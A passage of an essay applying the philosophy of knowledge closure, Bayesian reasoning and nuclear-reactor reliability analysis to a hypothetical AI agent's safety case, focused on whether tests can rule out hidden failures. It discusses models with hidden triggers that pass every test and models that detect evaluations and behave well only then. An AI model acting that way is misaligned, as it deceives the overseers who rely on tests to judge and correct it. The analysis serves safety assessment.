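*In Defence of Single-Premise Closure* replies with the case of Beth, a brilliant logician. A rival has had a chip put in Beth's brain that ruins nine out of ten of her deductions. One morning the chip fails to activate, and Beth reasons as well as ever from something she knows. She seems to know her conclusion. She was lucky to reason well, but once she had, the conclusion could be false only if the premise was false. In 2013, the philosopher Martin Smith similarly distinguished the risk that a way of reasoning produces *some* false belief from the risk that *this* particular belief is false.

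The reply is convincing about Beth, but it is less reassuring for someone reviewing M's safety case, who can't see whether its writers were reasoning well. If the argument has 50 steps and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a slip, the reviewer should start with a probability of only about 0.61 that all the steps are sound, even if they all are. The reviewer can raise that figure by checking the steps, but not by rechecking the evidence for the claims.

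### Support that does not shrink

Smith and the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen both described kinds of support that a conjunction does not lose as it grows.

Evidence gives a claim what Smith calls *normic support* if it would be abnormal, and so need explaining, for the claim to be false given that evidence. If a tester's log records that M refused a request when it did not, something must have gone wrong, perhaps a fault in the logging software or an edit to the file. If ticket 1 wins the lottery, no special explanation is needed, because some ticket had to win. "Ticket 1 will lose" therefore has no normic support, even though it is highly probable.

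Normic support agglomerates, because a conjunction is false only if one of its conjuncts is. If the falsity of any of the 100 claims would call for an explanation, so would the falsity of their conjunction. On Smith's account the authors may therefore believe that all 100 claims are true, even though the probability of this is only 0.37, while the lottery player may not believe even that ticket 1 will lose. This fits how people usually treat the two cases. However, the company needs to know how often log files go wrong before it releases M, and normic support doesn't measure that.

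N's normic support is also doubtful. If the company had a well-tested theory of how training produces hidden failures, and the theory ruled them out for M, a hidden failure would call for an explanation. Without such a theory, a hidden failure might just be something that large networks occasionally have. A good record among earlier agents would not help, since it supports N only the way the number of tickets supports "ticket 1 will lose".

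Cohen started from civil cases, in which a plaintiff may have to prove two separate points, each on the balance of probabilities. If the points are independent and each has a probability of 0.6, the probability of both is 0.36, so a plaintiff who has proved each point would still probably be wrong about at least one. Courts don't usually multiply the probabilities, and Cohen thought they were right not to. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977) he proposed ranking claims by how thorough a series of tests they had survived. On this ranking, a conjunction is as well supported as its weakest part.

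Cohen's ranking agrees with the arithmetic for "B and N", because N determines the result under both. The two disagree for the hundred claims. If all the claims have survived equally rigorous tests, their conjunction has the same rank as each claim, even though its probability may be 0.37 when each claim's is 0.99. The company can therefore use the ranking to choose which claim to work on next, but not to measure how much doubt there is in total.

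Some safety engineers use a related measure called Baconian probability, a name that goes back to Cohen. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, describes it as a count of defeaters, where "8|10" means that eight of the ten identified defeaters have been resolved. Resolving more of them raises confidence, but the measure does not define by how much. It also leaves out any defeater that nobody has thought of, which is a serious gap for N, because a case could score 10|10 before anybody has tried M with the payment library.

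### How assurance engineers combine claims

The most developed method for combining claims is Assurance 2.0, by the engineer Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they deny that a single number can express confidence in an assurance case, a broader kind of safety case that may also cover security or other properties. They first ask whether the argument is sound, meaning that each step follows logically and the underlying evidence is strong enough. Whoever writes the case must also look for defeaters and resolve them. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate probabilities only after this, mainly for less critical systems and for assessing the doubts that remain.

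They call a justification indefeasible if no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, takes this standard from epistemology. He thinks full knowledge of a system's safety would require omniscience, so engineers should aim for well-justified belief. Kaas and Habli use the word "knowledge" less strictly, allowing it to be fallible, but in practice the two views require much the same work.

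Some doubts cannot be resolved. A system may tolerate two faults, and there may be good reasons to expect no more than two, but three could still occur. Assurance 2.0 calls these residual doubts, and requires a safety case's authors to assess how likely and how serious they are and to record why they accept them. The admission in the introduction to M's safety case is a residual doubt. It applies to the case as a whole rather than to any particular claim, so the authors cannot resolve it by checking one. They should state what would follow if one of the claims turned out to be false.

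*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The main claim is that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This depends on three other claims: monitoring detects the attack within a day, staff revise the safety case within five days, and they switch the model off within one more day. Four further conditions must also hold. For illustration, the paper gives these seven components probabilities between 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying them gives about 0.17. The individual doubts add up to 1.5, so the lower bound on the probability that all seven hold is zero.

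Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95 per cent for this one fragment. Each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3 per cent, whether one multiplies probabilities or adds doubts. They expect developers to find this extremely difficult, and a full safety case has many more components. Multiplying probabilities requires the claims to be independent, but adding doubts does not, although they write that it does. They rightly doubt that these claims are independent, since all three may depend on the same budget and staff.

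They also point out that if every claim counts as necessary, adding one can only lower the total, so a thorough safety case may score worse than a careless one. Deleting 50 of M's claims could raise its score, but only by leaving out doubts that still exist.

Even the probabilities at the bottom are hard to justify. One way to judge a piece of evidence E for a claim C is to compare how probable E is if C is true with how probable it is if C is false, using for example

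log [P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C)].

Suppose M's ordinary tests would reveal a hidden failure 2 per cent of the time, and they come out clean. A clean result is certain if N is true and has a probability of 0.98 if N is false, so it raises the probability of N only from 0.70 to about 0.704. Real evidence can be similarly weak. According to *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), later work by Barrett and colleagues assessed the evidence in a Google DeepMind argument that a model lacked certain abilities, including stealth. The substitute tasks used as tests only weakly confirmed the stronger claims.

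### Revised formulas and their critics

By the end of 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented the method, no longer recommended multiplying probabilities or adding doubts for general use, though they kept both for certain kinds of step (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). The results were almost always very low, and they took little account of how the argument worked. In the new method, the assessor asks why a step has several claims under it.

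Sometimes the claims are different grounds for the same conclusion. If testing makes engineers 95 per cent confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and an independent analysis of the code makes them 90 per cent confident, they multiply the doubts (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005) and get a confidence of 99.5 per cent. Combining grounds in this way could also raise confidence in N. Suppose red teaming alone would make the company 70 per cent confident in N, and studying M's internals alone would do the same. If the two methods fail independently, the combined confidence is 91 per cent. But if a trigger that defeats one method also defeats the other, the combined confidence may still be only 70 per cent.

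In other cases the claims cover different hazards, and Bloomfield and Rushby take a weighted average of the confidence in each. In their example one hazard carries 60 per cent of the risk, another 30 per cent and everything else 10 per cent. With confidences of 90, 95 and 80 per cent, the average is 90.5 per cent. This is a sensible estimate of how likely a system is to cope with whichever hazard turns up. The probability that it would cope with *all* of them is at most 80 per cent, by the upper Fréchet bound. M's customers will between them run it under many conditions, so a weighted average of B and N would overstate the probability of the joint claim.

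Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA had already criticised numerical methods on similar grounds. They examined twelve published methods and changed the inventors' examples until the results became implausible. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss several of these altered examples. In one, 19 claims have high confidence and one has very low confidence, yet the whole still passes under an averaging method. In another, two claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but splitting the stronger claim into ten claims at 95 per cent raises the average to 90.9 per cent.

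In the example most relevant to hidden failures, Graydon and Holloway used a safety case that listed a system's hazards and dealt with each one. When they lowered the confidence that the list was complete from 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from about 90 per cent to about 86 per cent. A company that used this method for M could be nearly certain that its list of failures was incomplete and still report that M was probably safe.

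Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids such results because it checks the logic first. Nobody would accept a claim as true with only 0.01 per cent confidence in it, so the case would fail before anyone calculated anything. They also multiply by the confidence that the list is complete, which would bring the final figure down to 0.009 per cent. This answers the extreme examples well, but it is less clear how the check handles a claim like N at 0.70. If the reviewers accept N, the averaging formulas can hide how weak it is. If they reject it, the case fails, and that result depends on how much confidence they required to accept a claim.

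People still disagree about whether to use numbers at all. Diemert, Shortt and Weber found practitioners sceptical that a number could capture a nuanced assessment. Bloomfield and Rushby offer a historical example for each side. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, officials understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, and a number might have exposed the disagreement. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers worried about seals in cold weather.

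Even a rough number can show where most of the risk lies. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a formula from guidance on nuclear power plants:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂.

P is the probability that the safety argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is correct, and R₂ is the risk if it is not. Suppose M's safety case puts the chance of a serious accident at one in a million per year, but the chance would be one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. If the company is 95 per cent confident in the argument, the overall risk is about one in 20,000 per year, roughly fifty times the figure in the safety case. About 98 per cent of that risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Lowering R₁ further would therefore make almost no difference, whereas halving the doubt about the argument, or halving the harm M could do if the argument is wrong, would cut the overall risk nearly in half.

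## A model that passes every test

Visitors to a zoo see a striped animal in a pen marked "Zebras". They know what zebras look like, and they seem to know that this is one. But they have not examined its coat or questioned the keepers, and a mule that the zoo had painted to resemble a zebra would look the same. The philosopher Fred Dretske introduced this example in *Epistemic Operators* (1970). He thought that the visitors know that the animal is a zebra but do not know that it is not a painted mule, even though they can see that the first implies the second.

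M raises the same problem. Call M *sound* if the joint claim, B and N, is true of it. If M is sound, it is not a model that passes its tests but has a hidden failure they cannot trigger. Such a model would have produced the same results, though. If the company is in the visitors' position, it may know that M is sound without knowing N. Since "M is sound" means "B and N", distribution would then fail. So would the earlier argument that a company that doesn't know N cannot know the joint claim, however much it tests B.

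### Sensitivity

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that a person knows p only if she would not believe p if it were false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity. She meets it if, of all the possible situations in which p is false, she does not believe p in the one most like the actual situation. Nozick's full theory also requires that she would believe p if it were true, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles*.

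Nozick refined the condition to handle a case in which a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him away and tell her he was fine, so she would still believe it. Yet she surely knows that he is well. Nozick therefore held fixed the method by which she forms her belief. If the boy were ill and she judged by looking at him, she would notice. In Dretske's version, a reason is conclusive for p if the person would not have that reason unless p were true.

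The two theories agree about the zoo case. The visitors' belief that the animal is a zebra is sensitive, because if it were not a zebra, it would be something like a rhino, and they would not take it for a zebra. Their belief that it is not a painted mule is insensitive, because they would still hold it if the animal were one.

Dretske (2014), in *The Case against Closure*, makes the same point about measuring instruments. When the pointer on a working meter stands at 5, it indicates that the quantity is 5 units, but it does not indicate that the meter isn't broken and showing 5 when the quantity is really 2. Repeating M's tests will not settle whether they can bring out a hidden failure, just as looking harder at the pointer will not settle whether the meter is broken.

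Now suppose that if M had not been sound, it would have been openly defective, perhaps deleting files in front of the testers. It would have failed its tests, and the company would not have believed that it was sound. The belief in "B and N" is therefore sensitive. But if N were false, M would still have passed, and the company would still have believed N. If the company meets the other conditions for knowledge, Nozick's theory gives

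K(B ∧ N) ∧ ¬KN.

This is why Nozick had to reject distribution. If a conjunction were false, the false part would be the one that could more easily have been false. Sensitivity therefore depends only on whether someone would still believe the conjunction if that part were false. Dretske's theory also implies that distribution fails, although in 1970 he thought it fairly obvious that someone who knows "P and Q" knows Q.

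Dretske and Nozick accepted such results because they wanted to answer the sceptic, who argues that nobody can know they are not a brain in a vat, fed artificial experiences, and therefore that nobody can know they have hands. Both accept the premise but deny that the conclusion follows. Dretske argues that what we learn from perception, memory and testimony has implications that those sources cannot establish, so if knowing something required knowing everything it implies, we would know almost nothing about the world.

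A hidden failure is a far more realistic possibility than being a brain in a vat. Dretske held that knowing something means ruling out the *relevant* alternatives, those that could really have happened in the circumstances. Zoos have little reason to paint mules to look like zebras, but developers look for open defects and train them away, so if the finished M is unsound, the remaining fault may well be one that the tests do not show. In that case the company would believe M was sound even if it were not, and its belief in the joint claim is insensitive too. Dretske's and Nozick's theories therefore help the company only if a hidden failure is a more remote possibility than an open defect, and passing ordinary tests does not establish that.

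### The cost of giving up distribution

Saul Kripke found a case that poses a problem for Nozick's theory. A driver is passing through countryside where many of the barns are fakes, but none of the fakes is red. Unaware of this, she looks at a real red barn. Her belief that it is a red barn is sensitive, because nothing else there looks like a red barn, but her belief that it is a barn is not, because she would still take it for a barn if it were a fake of another colour. On the simple version of the theory, she therefore knows that it is a red barn but not that it is a barn.

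Dretske replied that the result depends on which feature of her evidence causes the belief. If she believes it is a barn because it looks like a *red* barn, she has a conclusive reason for both claims. This restores the agreement between them, but Alspector-Kelly thinks it does so in the wrong direction. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman, 1976), where the fake barns come from, the driver does not know that the real barn is a barn. It is hard to see why a fact about colour that she is unaware of should give her that knowledge.

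John Hawthorne's *The Case for Closure* (2014), a reply to Dretske, gives an example that this repair does not cover. Someone eats a modest portion of salmon, knows that she has eaten less than a pound, and infers that she has eaten less than fourteen pounds. Suppose that eating fourteen pounds would make her hallucinate that she had eaten very little. She might then have the same evidence after eating fourteen pounds, so by Dretske's test she does not know that she ate less than that.

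Another of Hawthorne's examples matters more for safety cases. A woman with a headache has no conclusive reason to believe that she is not a brain in a vat, but she does have one to believe "I have a headache and I am not a brain in a vat", because if that were false, it would be because she had no headache. The company could argue the same way for "M's code usually compiles, and M has no hidden failure". If this were false, the most likely reason would be that the code did not usually compile, and the tests would have shown that. The claim therefore passes the sensitivity test although nobody has looked for hidden failures. A reviewer should not accept a standard that an author can meet by attaching an easily tested claim to an unexamined one.

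Nozick's theory also has trouble keeping N out. He kept the rule that whoever knows p, and infers "p or q" from it, knows "p or q". He also let people extend their knowledge to logically equivalent claims. These two rules are enough:

(1) K(B ∧ N)

(2) K((B ∧ N) ∨ N), by adding "or N"

(3) KN, because "(B and N) or N" is equivalent to N

The company ends up knowing N without using distribution. Dretske's 1970 paper also left open a route through distribution. "It is a zebra" is equivalent to "it is a zebra and not a painted mule", and distribution then gives "it is not a painted mule". Alspector-Kelly concludes that both theories are inconsistent as their inventors stated them. Blocking both routes requires giving up either the rule about equivalent claims or both distribution and the rule for adding "or". All three rules are very plausible. Closure deniers reply that it is just as plausible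 that nobody can learn from the animal's being a zebra, by any chain of inference, that it is not a painted mule.

Di Bello (2017), in *Can Probability Theory Explain Why Closure Is Both Intuitive and Prone to Counterexamples?*, thinks that anyone who denies closure should give up the rule about equivalent claims and keep distribution. Some theories do this by appealing to subject matter. "It is a zebra" is not about paint, so a person could know it while knowing nothing about painted mules. But this does not help with the joint claim, which mentions hidden failures. On these theories, a company that knows "B and N" also knows N. If it doesn't know N, it can at most know a claim that leaves out hidden failures, such as B.

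Closure deniers also have to accept that the company might truthfully say something as odd as "We know M is sound, but not whether it has a hidden failure." Keith DeRose called sentences like this abominable conjunctions. Dretske replies that a sentence can sound absurd and still be true. His example is "The refrigerator is empty, but has lots of things in it", which is true because even an empty refrigerator contains gas molecules.

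Hawthorne answers that the oddity arises in belief as well as in conversation. If he thinks someone knows P and has deduced Q from it, he finds himself believing that she knows Q, whether or not anybody says so. He also asks us to imagine somebody who asserts P, agrees that Q follows, refuses to assert Q and takes nothing back. A reviewer would not accept this for long from an executive, with M's soundness as P and N as Q.

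Alspector-Kelly has a better defence. A couple read on a timetable that their train leaves in half an hour. While the wife fetches coffee, the husband checks with the ticket agent that the timetable is still current. He can sensibly say that his wife knows when the train leaves, though she doesn't know that the timetable is still current. Similarly, an auditor who had established N might say that the company knows M is sound, although only the auditor knows that there is no hidden failure. The company cannot say this of itself, because it would have to assert N while admitting that it does not know N. The defence is therefore of little use to the company, which has to make the safety case itself.

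### Keeping distribution

Sensitivity is also too strict in some ordinary cases. Someone who left a glass of iced lemonade outside for four hours in 35-degree heat knows that the ice has melted. If it had not melted, because somebody had moved the glass to a fridge, she would still believe that it had. So the company might still know N even though its belief in N is insensitive. A good theory of training might support N the way our knowledge of heat supports her belief about the ice.

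Many philosophers now prefer modal safety, which requires that p be true in every nearby situation in which the person believes p. Williamson uses this condition to defend agglomeration. Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard also defend versions of it, partly because it seems to preserve closure. If no zoo would easily have painted a mule, the visitors can know both that the animal is a zebra and that it is not a painted mule. Likewise, if models like M could not easily have had hidden failures, the company can know both the joint claim and N.

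But then M's tests don't explain why the belief in N is modally safe. If N is true in every nearby situation, a belief in N could not easily have been false, whatever it was based on, even an astrologer's word. Alspector-Kelly calls such beliefs vacuously safe. Imagine two companies with identical test results and sound models. The first company's training method could not easily have produced hidden failures, but the second's could. Only the first company's belief in N is modally safe, and neither company can tell from its test results which position it is in.

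Defenders can reply that modal safety is necessary but not sufficient for knowledge. That seems right, but they must then say what else the company needs, and the obvious candidate is evidence for N. A variant of the lottery example supports this. Suppose a ball with one of a player's numbers is stuck in the machine's wire, so she could not easily win. She knows nothing about the ball, and she still does not seem to know that her ticket will lose.

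Modal safety may not preserve closure in every case either. A car owner sees on a monitor that her Lamborghini is in its parking space and infers that nobody has stolen it. She could easily have lent it that day to a friend who is secretly a thief, and she would have watched him drive away still believing that nobody had stolen it. So her belief that the car is not stolen could easily have been false, even though her belief about where it is could not. Defenders respond by counting only situations in which the belief has the same basis, including the basis of any premise it was inferred from. This way of identifying a basis is still controversial.

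Others keep closure by letting the standard for knowledge vary. Stine (1976), in *Skepticism, Relevant Alternatives, and Deductive Closure*, held that she knows the animal is a zebra despite having no particular evidence that it is not a painted mule. On this approach, usually called contextualism, painted mules are not a relevant possibility in ordinary conversation. If someone seriously raises the possibility, the standard rises, and speakers in that conversation can no longer truly say that the visitors know the animal is a zebra or that it is not a painted mule. Safety reviewers deliberately raise the possibility of hidden failures, so they should not credit the company with knowing that M is sound until it has good evidence for N, even if customers who have never heard of hidden failures may apply a lower standard.

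### Learning N from the tests

According to closure, a person who knows M is sound, and believes N because it follows, knows N. Transmission is a stronger principle, which adds that she knows N because she made that inference. Closure can hold where transmission fails. In one of Dretske's examples, a guest at a wine tasting sees that there is still wine in a bottle, which implies that the liquid is not coloured water. She knows that it is not coloured water, but only because she tasted it earlier.

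Suppose the company had established N by studying M's internals before it ran the tests. It could then come to know the joint claim from the tests, and distribution would hold. But inferring N from M's soundness would give the company no new grounds for N.

The inference is useless as a check on whether M merely passes its tests, because the company will conclude that it does not, whatever the results. If M passes, the company concludes that M is sound and therefore does not merely pass. If M fails, it does not merely pass either. The company can work this out before running any tests, so reaching the conclusion afterwards cannot count as a discovery.

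Some philosophers infer that a person must know N *before* she can learn from the tests that M is sound. Otherwise the results support only "M is sound, or it has a hidden failure that these tests do not trigger", which is little more than B. Alspector-Kelly objects that this demand may lead to a regress. If the company's grounds for N are fallible, it must already know that those grounds are not misleading, and so on. A reviewer can make the weaker demand for some evidence for N that does not depend on the tests of B.

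Treating the inference as a source of knowledge also encourages complacency after release. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver who knows that her car is in a certain car park. If it is there, any evidence that it is not must be misleading, so she decides to ignore a report that someone has towed it. By the same reasoning, a company that knew M was sound could dismiss every later report of a back door. Philosophers disagree about where the argument goes wrong, but people can lose knowledge based on fallible grounds when new evidence arrives. A report of a back door may be the first evidence that bears on N.

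### How a clean result changes the probabilities

Suppose that before testing, the company gives a probability of 0.90 that M is sound, 0.05 that it is openly defective, and 0.05 that it has a hidden failure. For simplicity, this example ignores models with both kinds of fault. A sound model always passes, and so does a model with a hidden failure, because the tests do not contain its trigger. An openly defective model passes one time in ten.

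| | Before testing | Chance of passing | After one pass | After very many passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (B and N) | 0.90 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.947 |
| Openly defective (B false, N true) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0 |
| Hidden failure (B true, N false) | 0.05 | 1 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| B | 0.95 | | 0.995 | 1 |
| N | 0.95 | | 0.948 | 0.947 |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that M is sound after one pass is

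0.90 / (0.90 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.90 / 0.955 ≈ 0.942.

The joint claim has gained, but N, which is part of it, has fallen from 0.95 to 0.948.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 models, 900 are sound, 50 are openly defective and 50 have a hidden failure. Only 45 models fail the test, all of them openly defective. Removing them slightly raises the share of hidden failures among the remaining models, from 50 in 1,000 to 50 in 955. It also raises the share of sound models. The joint claim becomes more probable only because the test reduces doubt about B.

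More tests of this kind will eventually remove the last five openly defective models. The 900 sound models and the 50 with a hidden failure pass every time, so their ratio stays at 18 to 1. The probability of the joint claim can therefore never rise above 900/950, or about 0.947, and N falls towards the same figure. If the company had started with probabilities of 0.75 for a sound model and 0.20 for a hidden failure, the limit would have been about 0.79. The limit depends entirely on what the company believed about hidden failures before testing, which these tests cannot correct.

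Di Bello gives an example with the same pattern. When a person sees her hands, the probability that she has hands rises from 1/2 to 2/3, but the probability that she is *not* a brain in a vat falls from 3/4 to 2/3. If evidence gave knowledge only of claims whose probability it raises, the tests could give the company knowledge of "B and N" but not of N. This would be another failure of distribution, and Di Bello counts it against the proposal. Treating a claim as known once it is probable enough doesn't help either, because if 0.942 is enough for the joint claim, then N was already probable enough at 0.95, before anyone ran a test.

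Evidence raises the probability of N only if it is more likely when N is true than when N is false. With these figures, a model without a hidden failure passes about 95.3 per cent of the time, because a few such models are openly defective. A pass therefore supports N only if the test catches more than about 4.7 per cent of hidden failures. If the test caught 2 per cent of them, a pass would leave the probability of N slightly below 0.95.

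Goldman calls a perceptual mechanism reliable to the extent that contrary features of the environment would produce contrary perceptions. By that standard, washing the animal or testing its DNA is a reliable way to rule out a painted mule. For M, the company could search for unusual triggers, look inside the network for mechanisms that respond to them, or study whether its training could have produced such a disposition. It could also make tests harder to distinguish from real use, since a model that can detect when it is being tested (evaluation awareness) might behave well only then.

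Suppose M has passed its ordinary tests once, and the company then runs a search that detects half of all hidden failures and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, N rises from 0.948 to 0.973 and the joint claim from 0.942 to 0.968. If a search that detects nine in ten hidden failures finds nothing, N rises to 0.995 and the joint claim to 0.989. One such search raises the joint claim far more than any number of ordinary tests, provided that the company is right about how often the search succeeds. The company would have to check that rate on models known to have hidden failures.

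## Nuclear reactor protection

Nuclear engineers have also had to decide how far to rely on the claim that a safety system contains no faults. Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast, has a protection system with two channels. The primary is a computer system with about 100,000 lines of code, and the secondary is hard-wired and needs no software. Either channel can shut down the reactor by itself. A *demand* is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down, and engineers judge a protection system by how likely it is to fail on one.

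At Sizewell B that probability had to be no more than one in ten million. According to *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, this was typically split into one in 1,000 for the primary channel and one in 10,000 for the secondary. Multiplying these figures was justified by the claim that the secondary channel was simple hardware. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, add that nobody thought it plausible that the primary channel's software was free of faults. They write only that it "might have been possible" to claim this for the secondary channel, so the argument from a fault-free channel is their later analysis and may not be the one the operator made.

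Hansard's *Sizewell B* records that in 1991 a minister told Parliament that the nuclear inspectorate would not let the primary channel's software operate until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. The reactor has generated electricity since 1995, so the inspectors evidently accepted a case, though this does not show that they endorsed the multiplication.

### How much testing can show

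Suppose a channel fails on a fraction p of demands. The chance that it handles n independent demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1/1,000, this chance falls to 1 per cent after about 4,600 demands:

0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01.

Engineers who see 4,600 demands without a failure can therefore be 99 per cent confident that the channel fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. This means that a channel with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the test without a failure. The probability that the channel is good enough also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

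Claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many tests. A claim of one failure in 10,000 demands needs about 46,000 tests, the figure that ONR gives its inspectors, and a claim of one in ten million needs about 46 million, which would take 88 years at one test a minute, nonstop. ONR also expects the engineers to draw the tests at random, in the proportions that demands occur in service, and to start each test with the system in the same state. The engineers need a dependable way to tell whether the system responded correctly.

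Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar limit from the Bayesian side. They imagine an observer who starts with no opinion about how often a program fails and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. For this observer, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

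A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure before the odds of another billion are even. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing one copy would take over a million years, on average, to produce a single failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

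Repairing faults as they appear does not remove the difficulty, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it had not.

The same arithmetic applies to M. If M completes 4,600 representative tasks without misbehaving, the company can be 99 per cent confident that it misbehaves on fewer than one task in 1,000. At a rate just below that limit, M could still fail nearly 1,000 times in a million customer tasks. The result is useful evidence for B, but a trigger that occurs in one task in a million would probably not appear in the tests. If M can tell tests from real use, the tests are not a representative sample, however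 many the company runs.

The company might instead point to its record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next attempt a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. Even if the company knew that ten earlier agents had no hidden failure, the probability of N would be only 11/12, or about 0.92. The calculation also assumes that M resembles its predecessors in relevant respects, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no convincing way to measure this resemblance.

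### Why two failure rates do not simply multiply

If one channel fails on one demand in 1,000 and so does another, it is tempting to conclude that both fail together on one in a million. But some demands are harder than others. Suppose that 1 per cent of demands are hard, that each channel fails on a tenth of the hard ones, and that neither ever fails on the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000. Even if the channels fail independently on the hard demands, both fail on

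0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1/10,000

of all demands, a hundred times the tempting figure. In general, the probability of a joint failure is the product of the two failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the same demands trouble both channels. Experiments have found that programs by separate teams do not fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence at very high levels of reliability.

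Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking how likely the secondary channel is to be *perfect*, meaning that no fault in its design will ever make it fail. Let p be the probability that the primary channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and q the probability that the secondary channel is imperfect. One can interpret q as the share of imperfect channels among all those that similar engineers would produce for the same task by the same methods.

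The system survives a demand if the primary channel works, and it also survives if the secondary is perfect. It can fail only if the primary fails *and* the secondary is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect secondary channel fails every time the primary does. This gives

P(system fails) ≤ P(primary fails and secondary imperfect)

= P(primary fails | secondary imperfect) × q

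= p × q.

The last line assumes that, once p and q are known, a fault in the secondary channel does not change the primary's chance of failing on this demand. This is reasonable because both channels already exist when the demand arrives, and the primary fails on a fraction p of demands whether or not the secondary contains a fault. The argument also holds when some demands are harder than others, because imperfection is a property of the whole channel and does not vary between demands.

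With p at 1/1,000 and q at 1/100, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. Engineers can estimate p by testing and support a low q with mathematical proof and close analysis of a simple design. A 1 per cent doubt that the secondary channel is perfect is tolerable here, though it would be alarming if the reactor depended on that channel alone.

### When the two numbers are uncertain

Nobody knows p and q exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be connected. If the primary channel fails in testing, she may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the reactor, and so doubt the secondary channel too. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of such a misunderstanding. If there was one, p is 0.01 and q is 0.1, and otherwise both are practically zero. Her average for p is 0.001 and her average for q is 0.01, as before, but her probability of system failure is 0.1 ×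 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is ten times what she would get by multiplying the averages.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest putting all such worries into one term, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels, and assuming that the system always fails if there is one. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × p × q,

where p and q are now the assessor's averages if there is no common fault. For C they propose one in 100,000, borrowing from a limit that British nuclear assessors use for common faults. With the earlier figures, the system's probability of failure is then about two in 100,000. However good the two channels are, the figure cannot fall below C, which is a hundred times the one in ten million that Sizewell B needed. Littlewood and Rushby think that a much smaller C might be defensible for common faults alone, but they chose the larger value so that it would also cover any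 remaining connection between beliefs about p and q.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand*, analyse the same kind of system. Their rule, as Littlewood and Rushby report it, is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95 per cent confident that p is below 1/10,000 and 90 per cent confident that q is below 1/10,000, she can be 85 per cent confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The rule holds however her beliefs about p and q are connected. But it does not limit the risk in the remaining 15 per cent of cases, so it cannot by itself give her an overall probability of failure.

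A broader approach, conservative Bayesian inference, asks assessors to state only the prior beliefs they can defend. They then calculate the worst conclusion compatible with those beliefs and the test results. Suppose they give a channel a 90 per cent chance of being perfect, and decline to guess how often it fails if it is not. The channel then handles 4,600 demands without a failure. If an imperfect version fails on a fraction r of demands, the probability of failure on the next one is

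0.1 × r × (1 − r)⁴⁶⁰⁰ / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − r)⁴⁶⁰⁰].

If r were large, the tests would probably have exposed the fault, and if r were tiny, the fault would do little harm, so the worst value lies in between, at about one failure in 4,400 demands. At that value, the probability of failure on the next demand is about one in 117,000. An assessor who began by treating every failure rate as equally likely would get a much higher probability from the same tests, about one in 4,600.

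*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues) extends the analysis from a perfect channel to a "quasi-perfect" one, which may have faults but is very unlikely ever to fail in service. The company could relax N in the same way, by tolerating triggers so rare that M will almost certainly never encounter one. That would be risky if an attacker who learned of a trigger could produce it at will.

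### "Or" and "and"

The absence of faults has a different role in the two safety cases. The reactor is safe on a given demand if "the primary channel works *or* the secondary is perfect", whereas M's safety case requires "B *and* N". The table shows how doubts about the two parts of each case combine when the parts are independent.

| Doubt about first part | Doubt about second part | Doubt about "first or second" | Doubt about "first and second" |
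|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.011 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.0101 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.002 |

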